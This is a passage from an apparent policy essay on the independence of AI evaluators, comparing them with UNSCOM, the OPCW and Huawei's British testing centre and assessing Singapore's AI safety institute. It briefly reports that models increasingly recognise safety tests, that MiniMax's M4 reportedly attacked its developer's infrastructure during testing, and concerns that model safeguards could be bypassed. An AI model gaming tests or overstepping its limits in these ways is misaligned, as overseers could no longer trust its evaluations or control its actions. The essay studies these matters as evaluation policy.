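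This traffic helped American military planners but had almost nothing to do with banned weapons. American officials had considered the risk that discovery would discredit international arms control, but thought discovery was unlikely. They didn't tell Ekeus or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, about the operation. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA did tell the American who served as deputy to both men, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge, who disclosed little about his work. The US government eventually recalled the colonel. Whatever its reason, it was able to withdraw an UNSCOM official who was asking about its secret operation.

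Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and Ekeus doubted the story. He said Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and would have noticed anything that didn't belong. Vest and Madsen (1999) complained that press accounts of the spying barely agreed on which agencies had taken part or how. The American government neither confirmed nor denied this operation.

It did confirm another one, which UNSCOM's leaders had known about and is harder to condemn. Iraq was hiding weapons, so inspectors used scanners to listen to the units directing the concealment. Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, got the scanners from Israel's intelligence agency, according to Time. He later told the Boston Globe that the United States had taken over the listening system and shared nothing it learned. Butler denied letting the Americans take charge. UNSCOM needed intelligence to find what Iraq was hiding,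 and only governments could supply much of it. AI institutes face a similar problem when they need to know which techniques hostile hackers use.

### How UNSCOM lost its standing

The spying allegations concerned what the Americans collected and who received it, not whether anyone had falsified UNSCOM's findings about weapons. In March 1999 a UN panel concluded that inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes, though it saw critical gaps in what they knew about biological weapons. Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversaw the nuclear side. The panel was hardly an independent judge of the inspectors' work, but its report suggests that the people who knew the evidence best still trusted it.

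Butler accused Russia, China and France of hinting that inspectors might have contaminated Iraqi warheads with nerve agent, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Former UNSCOM Chairman Hits Back at Moscow, UN Leadership*. He said the three governments knew that the nerve agent samples in UNSCOM's Baghdad laboratory were tiny and kept for testing Iraqi material. Accusations of planting evidence are much easier to believe when an organisation has already given cover to spies.

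The espionage also weakened the inspectors' reply to Iraq's long-standing accusation that they were spying. In February 1999 a State Department spokesman still dismissed such charges as propaganda for Saddam Hussein. Gellman's report appeared a week later and suggested both that Iraq had hidden weapons and that the United States had used the inspections to spy. In terms of the earlier worked example, readers had good reason to raise their estimate that an outsider had captured UNSCOM, even though the capture they had learned about did not affect its verdicts on weapons.

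The spying scandal may not have ended UNSCOM by itself. Iraq had already shut inspectors out after American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Russia wanted to abolish the commission. Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, attributed the commission's apparent end to Iraq's refusal to disarm and a widening split in the Security Council. But UN officials and diplomats told the New York Times that the spying reports had reduced any chance of the inspections surviving (Crossette, 1999, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*). The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999.

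### What UNMOVIC changed

The new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), hired most of its staff as UN employees. The UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government and governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC also trained specialists who joined for a single inspection, then gave them UN contracts. Experts on a government's payroll could take part only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval.

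A small share of Iraq's oil export revenue funded UNMOVIC, according to the commission's *Basic facts*. Iraq was in effect paying its inspectors but had no say over the payments, so UNMOVIC's budget did not depend on the goodwill of Iraq or of any donor government.

UNMOVIC also restricted its dealings with intelligence agencies. Only the chairman and one office could receive intelligence from governments, and the official in charge of that office had to assess it critically before sharing it with the few people who needed it. Intelligence was to flow "one-way only", from governments to UNMOVIC. It was a little optimistic to expect this, because the plan also let the office ask agencies for clarification and tell them what might interest the inspectors, and an agency can learn a good deal from what inspectors ask.

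The change in employment was probably the most useful reform, because Washington could not have recalled a UN employee. It did less to protect against compromised equipment. UNMOVIC still expected to obtain some of its equipment in cooperation with governments, and employing inspectors on UN contracts doesn't help them find an antenna hidden inside a relay station.

The reform also reduced the inspectors' expertise. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those remaining on government contracts had to compete for the new posts. To placate Iraq, some members of the Security Council pressed UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, not to appoint experienced arms control specialists, according to de Messieres. Hiring independently of the governments that had lent staff thus let other governments argue for less experienced inspectors.

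UNMOVIC's independence did not give it much influence over what governments did. Just before the American-led invasion in March 2003, according to UNMOVIC, Blix told the Security Council that his staff's work programme seemed to have "only limited practical relevance in the current situation".

### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects its own member states, including the United States, a major contributor to its budget. José Bustani, a Brazilian, became its director-general in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the members renewed it by acclamation until May 2005.

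*Judgment No. 2232* of the International Labour Organization (ILO) Administrative Tribunal, which also hears employment disputes from many other international bodies, describes what happened next. On 28 February 2002, the American representative criticised Bustani's management and asked him to resign, but he stayed. In March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the OPCW's Executive Council, where 17 members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all members.

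The United States then called for a special session of all the member states. Before it met, the State Department published its complaints, and at the session the American representative accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency, negligence and destroying staff morale. On 22 April the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states taking part voted for his removal.

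Bustani argued the members had acted under pressure, because the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The OPCW denied that one country was responsible. It said some members had already had doubts in 2000 and had renewed his term only because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that a year would have been long enough to find one, since the organisation found his replacement in two months.

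The tribunal found that the OPCW's members "felt bound" to dismiss Bustani at the "insistent request" of the United States, and that their stated reasons were extremely vague. It did not decide whether he had managed the organisation badly or rule separately on the alleged threat. The OPCW had argued that the dismissal was a political decision, which a tribunal could not review. The judges disagreed, writing that if members could end a director-general's fixed term whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had defended himself before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had no such hearing.

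In July 2003 the tribunal set aside Bustani's dismissal. He had not asked for his job back, and the tribunal awarded him his lost pay up to May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs.

The United States exerted influence through the director-general's appointment and, if Bustani was right about the threat, through money as well. The tribunal's record contains no allegation that anyone altered an inspection result. But the next director-general knew what had happened to Bustani, so readers of later OPCW reports on matters important to Washington had some reason to wonder whether the wording was too careful.

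Bustani's fixed term gave him a claim to compensation but didn't keep him in office. The ruling came 15 months after the dismissal, and the OPCW, rather than the government that had led the campaign, had to pay the damages. This would do little to deter a government considering a similar campaign. The ruling may still help later directors, who can cite it before a vote and demand a hearing.

### Testers on Huawei's payroll

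Huawei won a major contract with the British telecoms company BT in 2005, according to TechRadar's *UK security experts criticise Huawei practices again*. As Huawei's equipment spread through British networks, the government wanted to know whether the equipment was safe. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. The company owned the centre, agreed its budget and supplied source code for it to examine.

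Huawei employed the people who tested its products, but British officials controlled most of the important decisions. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes how this worked. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior staff. Its cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), decided which products mattered to national security and approved each year's testing programme. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, and they generally needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

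From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government departments and telecoms operators. Members worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if they disagreed.

Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the British government paid for the audit. The auditors examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, test planning and reporting, as well as the help it received from Huawei. In the audit covering 2018 they found only one weakness, which they rated as low. Huawei had sometimes delivered code, equipment or information late.

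The audit did not cover independence from GCHQ, and the board had also told the auditors not to assess whether the overall governance model was appropriate. The results could reassure a British reader, whose main worry was Huawei, but a Chinese reader who suspected that British intelligence controlled the centre would have learned nothing from them.

### What the centre found in 2018 and 2019

In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security, according to its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016). Two years later it could offer "only limited assurance". One serious problem was how Huawei turned its source code into working software, according to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

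Programmers write source code, and a build process converts it into the binary that runs on the equipment. The centre could read Huawei's source code, but Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same binary from it each time. The testers therefore couldn't prove that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. By the time of the 2018 report, after a great deal of work, one of the four products in a pilot had a repeatable build, but no British operator was able to install that version. AI evaluators face a simpler form of the problem when a developer gives them one version of a model and releases another.

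In 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security. The centre had compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base stations. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. The newer one had only six complete copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had redefined a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

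The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It thought they reflected poor basic engineering, which left openings for many kinds of attacker.

### How far each side accepted the findings

Huawei rejected many of these findings when the centre first reported them in 2016. By the end of 2018 it had accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The board described the money as only an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. The board, which included Huawei executives, agreed its 2019 report unanimously. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) called the findings "vital input".

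Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, also drew a conclusion that the report doesn't support when he said it showed that Huawei's equipment "has no backdoors" (Huawei, 2019). The NCSC had only given its view on what caused the defects it knew about. The centre couldn't rule out a backdoor because it couldn't match the code it had read to the software in use.

The same report bolstered American officials' concerns with significant technical detail, according to *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. The selective reading continued in 2021. The board praised Huawei for fixing particular problems but saw no overall improvement in the quality of its software. When asked for comment, Huawei quoted the praise, according to Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*.

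The 2019 findings are nevertheless unusually credible, because each main conclusion went against the interest of someone who helped produce it. People paid by Huawei found the defects, and Huawei acknowledged them. A British intelligence agency, which a Chinese reader might expect to blame Beijing, said it did not think the Chinese state was responsible for them.

The Huawei testing centre worked because Huawei paid for it but could not choose the products, the senior staff or the conclusions, and because its oversight board published technical detail. The yearly audit helped less, though it gave early warning of late deliveries. Huawei probably also tolerated the criticism because it wanted to keep selling to British operators. Britain has much less leverage over American AI developers, which can withhold an unreleased model from its institute and still sell the finished product in Britain.

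### American sanctions and the Huawei centre

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British subsidiary on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The testing centre was then part of that subsidiary, so the sanctions applied to it too. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* states that the listing reduced the centre's productivity during 2020. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list, though Huawei still owned it indirectly. The United States had disrupted a British evaluator by targeting its owner, though nothing suggests that it meant to hinder the testing, which had given it useful evidence against Huawei.

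American policy also seems to have affected British decisions more than the centre's findings did. In January 2020, ten months after the harsh report, the British government still allowed Huawei equipment in 5G networks, with a cap of 35%. In May the United States tightened its rules on products made abroad with American technology. The NCSC worried that neither it nor the centre could provide sufficient assurance about some of the affected products. In July the government banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until 2027 to remove what they had.

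Testing also could not settle the whole dispute, because inspecting a company's current code cannot show what a government might later order the company to do. IT World Canada noted that the oversight board did not address the allegation that Chinese law could force Huawei to help China's intelligence agencies.

The centre's independence weakened slightly during 2020. A contractual matter, which the board linked to uncertainty over a new telecoms security bill, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products for testing. Huawei's letter giving the centre's managing director authority over money, hiring and purchasing expired on 20 December, and the replacement came late. Six of the nine hardware deliveries the centre requested that year were also late. The board was satisfied that the delays had not affected the centre's work, and some may have been due to the pandemic. But Huawei was losing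 its place in the British market, and therefore losing much of its reason to cooperate.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

UN inspectors in Iraq had a legal right to immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle. Iraq had accepted inspections as part of a ceasefire after losing a war, and it still sometimes shut the inspectors out. No AI institute has a comparable right to enter a developer's offices in another country or demand its records. The United States and China are also far better placed than Iraq was to refuse such inspections, since each has a veto in the Security Council. Of the three cases, the OPCW's position in 2002 is the closest to that of an international AI evaluator, because it had displeased a government that was also one of its main funders.

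Weapons inspectors also deal with physical evidence. They can photograph a missile, watch someone destroy it, or divide a chemical sample between laboratories in different countries. States can dispute such evidence too, as they did over nerve agent in Baghdad, but they are at least arguing about the same object. A dangerous ability in an AI model shows up only when someone elicits it, and two competent teams can get different results by prompting the model differently or giving it more attempts. Even the Huawei centre had an easier job in this respect, because its staff could search the source code and count the copies of a faulty library, whereas a model's trained parameters contain no readable list of what it can do.

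AI evaluators would also need to work faster. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine each relevant Huawei product at least once every two years, whereas Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 two months apart. An AI evaluator that had to wait 15 months for a tribunal, or about a year and a half to move into an unsanctioned company, could miss several generations of models.

These differences mostly leave AI evaluators weaker than the inspectors were. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can test them without permission, whereas UNSCOM needed Iraq's permission, or the threat of force, to look inside a factory.

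## Can an institute in a third country test American and Chinese models on its own terms?

A country with no leading AI company of its own can still download open-weight models and test them. It could therefore test many Chinese models without help, and perhaps American ones with some help. The case for giving this work to an institute outside the United States and China assumes that each power discounts the other's evaluator, that a third country has less at stake in their rivalry, that it can obtain both countries' models, and that both governments will accept its findings.

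An institute's access to American models can conflict with its credibility in China. Britain is a third country, and its institute has tested unreleased American models, probably in part because Britain is a close American ally. That alliance also gives readers in Beijing a reason to doubt the institute's reports. Beijing might find it easier to trust a country less closely allied with the United States, but that country would probably get less access to American models.

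Singapore is the most useful example. It runs an AI safety institute, has no world-leading AI developer of its own, and does business with both American and Chinese AI companies. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened applied AI laboratories there, and that Chinese firms such as Tencent have increased their investment in the country.

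### Do the two powers need an outsider?

There is little direct evidence of how American and Chinese officials read each other's test reports, but they have good reason to be sceptical. CAISI's mandate includes American dominance in AI standards, and the Commerce Secretary used its DeepSeek results to praise American AI. But suspicion is selective, as Xinhua readily reported British criticism of American models even though the British institute works closely with CAISI. Governments may discount findings they dislike, in which case a new evaluator would help less than one might expect.

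In the earlier worked example, a pass from an American institute left an official in Washington 83% confident that an American model was safe, and an official in Beijing only 52% confident. Suppose both officials think there is a 30% chance that a Singaporean evaluator is captured. A pass from that evaluator would leave both of them 72% confident. They would agree, but the American official would have learned less than from the American institute, and neither would reach the 80% that the example required for action. For both to reach 80%, the evaluator would have to convince each government that the chance of capture was below about 15%.

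The American and Chinese governments do not need Singapore to test Chinese open-weight models, because their own laboratories can download them. Beijing would benefit most from a third-country institute's tests of closed American models, but those are also the hardest models for such an institute to get. Other governments have a broader need for outside testing, because many use AI from both countries and few have an institute of their own.

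### What Singapore has at stake

Singapore designated an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI Safety Institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, develops baseline policy, represents the institute abroad and works with the centre on testing. IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave the centre a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars (about US$39 million), starting in October 2022. The grant covers the centre's work on digital trust in general, whereas the British institute's initial £100 million was for AI safety alone.

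Working at a university probably gives the testers some distance from ministers. But IMDA's job includes building Singapore's digital economy, and the centre's objectives include strengthening the country's "status as a trusted hub". The institute doesn't say in its account of itself who decides whether to publish an awkward result.

The Singapore institute's mandate is to advance the science of AI testing, and the Digital Trust Centre adds that the institute should provide scientific input to Singapore's work on AI governance. Neither description includes judging American and Chinese models for the benefit of their governments. That would be a new goal under Debelle and Fischer's distinction, and Singapore's government would have to set it.

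The institute's work so far fits the existing mandate. It tests how well models behave in different languages and cultures and how AI agents handle routine tasks, and it studies effects on users, such as emotional dependency. It also worked with South Korea to study whether agents leak data. This work is valuable in a multilingual country, but fairly uncontroversial. The work it describes has not required it to announce that a leading company's model could help someone build a weapon, so nobody knows how Singapore's government would react to such a finding.

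Singapore also has a financial stake in Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026). More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, use Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's own index ranks Singapore second among 121 countries in use of Claude relative to population.

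On 14 October 2026, Singapore's ministry for digital development signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. It covers safety and evaluation as well as the use of AI by businesses and the public sector, according to *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models 'on soil' in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026). The ministry was thus arranging both to check Anthropic's models and to help people adopt them. There is no public sign that GIC or the ministry has tried to influence a test. But a Chinese official who read a favourable Singaporean report on Claude would know that the Singaporean state had invested in Anthropic.

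Singapore's commercial ties with Chinese companies don't cancel this out. A government that wants to keep both sides happy has reason to prefer reports that embarrass neither, so Singapore may be more tempted to publish bland reports than to take sides. In the worked example, an institute under that pressure would be inclined to pass every model, wherever it came from. Readers would learn little from its passes, but a serious fail would be credible because Singapore would be publishing it against its own interests.

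Singapore has less at stake than the United States or China in the narrow sense that it isn't competing for leadership in AI. Readers of its evaluations would still have to consider what it hoped to sell, attract or avoid losing.

### Who ran the models in the joint tests

The international network's joint tests are the best evidence that Singapore's institute can do more than host meetings. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the network's ten members did in the three exercises published by October 2026. These were a pilot in November 2024, a test of multilingual safety and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025.

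The PAAI framework covers four aspects of an evaluation: power (who controls it), access (the terms on which the evaluator gets its resources), adequacy (whether those resources are good enough for the purpose) and independence (how much freedom the evaluator has as a result). Power consists of design authority and infrastructure authority.

Adan and colleagues further divide design authority into framework authority and content authority. An institute with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer. An institute with only content authority contributes tasks or translations under someone else's rules. An evaluator has full infrastructure authority only if no provider can withdraw the resources at will during the funded period. A charitable grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, while free credits from a cloud company count only in part.

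An evaluator with both kinds of authority has what the paper calls "constrained independence", because it may still run short of money. One that designs tests but relies on others for the means to run them is in "dependent innovation". The EU AI Office did the reverse in the 2025 agent test, running cybersecurity evaluations that others had designed. An institute with neither kind of authority is in an "extractive collaboration", supplying labour or data for somebody else's evaluation.

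| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Gave input on the analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Role not recorded | Helped to lead and ran models | Translated, marked and analysed |
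| Australia | Role not recorded | Ran its own tests | Ran its own tests |
| France | Role not recorded | Supplied a benchmark | Wrote new tasks and ran its own tests |
| South Korea | Role not recorded | Translated, marked and analysed | Ran its own tests |
| EU AI Office | Role not recorded | Gave input on the analysis | Ran tests that others had designed |
| Canada | Role not recorded | Translated, marked and analysed | Translated, marked and analysed |
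| Kenya | Role not recorded | Marked and analysed | Wrote new tasks, translated, marked and analysed |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the multilingual test, Singapore tested two models in ten languages on its own platform, Moonshot, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. It also wrote the guide for human markers, built the tool that calculated the scores and led the analysis. The member institutes had discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore turned them into a working test.

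Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any exercise. In February 2025, Kenya marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili, while Canada did the same for Cantonese and Farsi and also checked translations. By July, Kenya was doing more of the design, writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on Moonshot and scored them by its own rules. Canada again worked on translation, marking and analysis.

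The comparison suggests that money alone does not explain who runs the models, since Canada is rich and Kenya is not. Both may have chosen to specialise in languages, although Kenya's institute, which has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, has no documented computing power of its own. The published reports are not enough to settle this, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

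Adan and colleagues also applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects and found that those with more infrastructure authority were more independent. They acknowledge that this link is "partly built into the definitions", because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. An evaluator that needs someone's permission to run a model scores lower by definition, even if nobody has ever interfered with its work.

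The study reports that, in its cases, design authority alone never raised independence above "partial". But its coding rules define partial independence as control over design and publication combined with reliance on infrastructure that someone can withdraw, so a project with only design authority could hardly have scored higher. The study is more informative about who held each kind of authority than about the consequences. It doesn't show that evaluators who use borrowed computers reach different conclusions about models.

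On this coding, Singapore was as well placed as Britain. However, it tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the multilingual exercise and Llama-3.1 405B in the pilot. All three are open-weight, so no developer could cut off access to them, and none is Chinese. The four models in Singapore's November 2024 testing challenge were not Chinese either, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025). Singapore's institute has shown that it can run a sizeable test on its own platform, but these exercises don't show whether it could keep that control with a closed American model, or how Beijing would respond to a bad result for a Chinese one.

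### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

For now, leading Chinese models are much easier to obtain than American ones. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, by Hall, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. An institute can download such a model and test it on its own computers, where the developer can't see the questions or end the test.

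A small private laboratory in Singapore has already made use of this. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, the founders of Neo Research, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). In June 2026 they reported that Chinese models were getting better at recognising tests, though American ones were still ahead. This goes further than convening, because Neo Research published an unwelcome finding about prominent Chinese developers. However, its test came originally from Anthropic, so an American developer had done much of the design.

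GovTech has also run a larger test, *Responsible AI Bench*, which compares 68 models on whether they refuse harmful requests specific to Singapore, recognise the limits of their knowledge and treat different groups fairly. A Singaporean agency deciding which model to buy could learn a lot from it. It is less informative about dangers that would concern the American and Chinese governments, and GovTech is itself a large user of Claude.

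Access to American models depends much more on the developer. The October memorandum covers testing, but Young and Yeo report that it gives Singapore no early access to Anthropic's models. In the same week, Anthropic held a session with Singapore's institute to train experts from government and civil society in evaluating AI. Anthropic knows a great deal about evaluation, and refusing its help would be wasteful. But evaluators who learn from a developer may also adopt that developer's view of what to test.

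Anthropic had also not yet managed to host its most advanced models in Singapore, so a Singaporean test of them would run on computers abroad, under the company's control. In June, Singapore signed a separate agreement with Microsoft to explore ways of testing advanced models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October, its government was still asking developers for more transparency and early warning of threats (AsiaOne, 2026, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*). Developers can decline these requests and let the voluntary agreements lapse.

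Once a company releases a closed model, Singapore can usually get black-box access to it, as any customer can. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers working on cyber defence, but that academics studying attacks find it much harder to get. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities may face the same difficulty, because they also need to study attacks.

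SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a safety result that it could match to a particular model for only 31 of them (3.6%), and nine of those 31 had results available by launch. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

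The companies may have tested more models privately. The percentage also counts a minor model from 2021 the same as a flagship from 2026, so it may understate disclosure for the models that matter most. China Economic Review gives no equivalent count for American companies, so the figure alone can't show how the two countries compare. It does show how often an outside evaluator of Chinese models would start without a published result to check.

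If a third-country institute tests every model as deeply as it can, it will examine the internals of Chinese models but only query American ones, and will probably find more problems in the Chinese models as a result. A reader in Beijing might then see little difference between its publications and CAISI's. If the institute instead limits itself to ordinary queries for every model, it will give up its best evidence about the Chinese ones.

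The imbalance may shrink because some Chinese models are becoming harder to obtain. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have begun to delay releasing their models' parameters, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax has also left some capabilities out of the public version of its new model, M4, and plans to offer them separately to a small group of "compliant domestic research institutions". A Singaporean institute would presumably not qualify, although a safety evaluator would most want to test these capabilities. MiniMax says that M4 broke modern encryption schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure during testing, so it has a good reason to be careful. But if other Chinese developers follow, an institute that relies on open weights for its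 independence will need permission in both countries.

### Pressure through models, chips and trade

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it can cut off foreign users. Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). This happened within about a day of Singapore's agreement with Microsoft on testing. GovConWire later described the restrictions as temporary and linked them to concerns that the models' safeguards could be bypassed. The restrictions affected business customers and some Anthropic employees.

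An evaluator that depends on a foreign company is also exposed to decisions by that company's government. A Singaporean team halfway through an evaluation of Mythos 5 would have had to stop, and Anthropic couldn't have helped, though nothing suggests that Washington was trying to stop foreign safety tests. American sanctions likewise disrupted the British centre that tested Huawei's equipment, although the centre was not their target.

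China has also asserted authority over a company based in Singapore. Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, moved its headquarters there in mid-2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. The following April, Beijing ordered the two companies to undo the deal. According to Ang, Manus's remaining presence in China was enough for Beijing to claim jurisdiction, whatever the company's legal status in Singapore. The case concerned a takeover, and China has less leverage over a university laboratory that downloads public files. It would have much more if the institute wanted a Chinese developer's unreleased model, its records, or interviews with its staff.

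An institute that tests open-weight models still depends on hardware suppliers. MiniMax's M4 has 2.7 trillion parameters, which take up 2.7 terabytes at one byte each. Just storing them would fill the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and running the model would take more. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would halve the storage needed but might make the model less accurate. Nvidia is American, and the US government controls exports of advanced AI chips. Singapore could lose access to new chips in a dispute unrelated to its institute, although those already in the institute's laboratory would keep working.

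Renting computing power is more flexible but easier to interrupt. A cloud company can end a contract, and its home government may order it to. An institute could rent from both an American and a Chinese provider, so neither could stop all its work. This would not help with a closed model, which runs only where its developer allows. Adan and colleagues found that none of the computing and credit programmes used by their African projects offered long-term access that renewed automatically, so even a friendly provider may leave an evaluator unsure whether it will have access next year.

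The United States and China also have commercial influence in Singapore. OpenAI committed 300 million Singapore dollars to the country's AI industry in May 2026, six times the grant behind the Digital Trust Centre. Chinese technology companies offer people with doctorates in AI between $150,000 and $273,000 a year for jobs in Singapore, according to Ang. Such salaries could draw away the institute's testers. Ministers can also see what Singapore could lose, even if the companies make no threats.

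Diplomatic alignment also matters. China has invited Singapore to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed, while the United States leads a coalition called Pax Silica. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has no common position on either, and Singapore was considering China's invitation in September (CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026)). Each new commitment would give one of the powers another reason to suspect Singapore's tests, even though joining such a group wouldn't make them inaccurate. Singapore's foreign ministry also has many other interests to consider when it decides.

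The United States currently has more leverage than China over a third-country evaluator because it has authority over the closed models and many of the chips. China's leverage could grow if more of its developers stop publishing their best weights. Neither government can take back a model the institute has already downloaded, so an institute worried about access should keep copies of the models it may need to test again.

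### Would both governments accept the results?

Singapore has brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on what AI safety research should cover. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

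The 14 members of the steering committee included four from Chinese universities and laboratories and four from American institutions. Other contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and two came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. The list also includes staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, but nobody from CAISI, the American government's own testing body.

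The document sets out research priorities and describes itself as "not a policy document". It says that sharing much of this research benefits every party, with little or no competitive disadvantage. That probably helps explain why so many rivals could agree, but it also makes their agreement limited evidence that they would accept a test's results. A developer can support better research into cyber risks and still reject a report that its own model is the most dangerous on the market.

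The Consensus could still help a third-country institute choose what to test. Its priorities include the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control over AI, as well as secure access for independent third parties. If Singapore tested for one of these dangers and someone objected to the choice, it could point out that American and Chinese experts had helped write the list. The Consensus therefore does more than show that Singapore can bring experts together, but no contributor promised to give Singapore a model or accept its findings.

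Chinese and foreign evaluators may not agree on what to test. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a CAICT report found that their safety tests used overlapping methods but had different priorities. Chinese tests paid more attention to whether a model complied with China's laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasised the risks of advanced AI and malicious intent. The American and Chinese governments would therefore disagree about a test of political content before anyone ran it. They are more likely to agree on a test of whether a model can break into a power station's network, because both have power stations to protect.

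A government might privately accept a Singaporean report as evidence and still dismiss it in public, and the report would have done some good. Getting a government to act on the report, for example by restricting its own country's best model, is harder. The government would have to trust the institute's methods, believe that its rival would face the same standard, and be willing to accept the consequences.

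Singapore's leaders seem to want something larger than a national institute. At the United Nations in September 2026, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan proposed a framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause, but that institutions to set safeguards and standards would help (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). The proposal includes common testing standards and possibly a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements (Zaidi, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*, 2026).

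An international body could have advantages that Singapore lacks, such as a treaty right of access and staff who don't work for one government. But the United States and China would have to agree to those things, and the OPCW's experience suggests that a powerful member can still remove the person in charge. A national institute can start sooner, with the models it already has.

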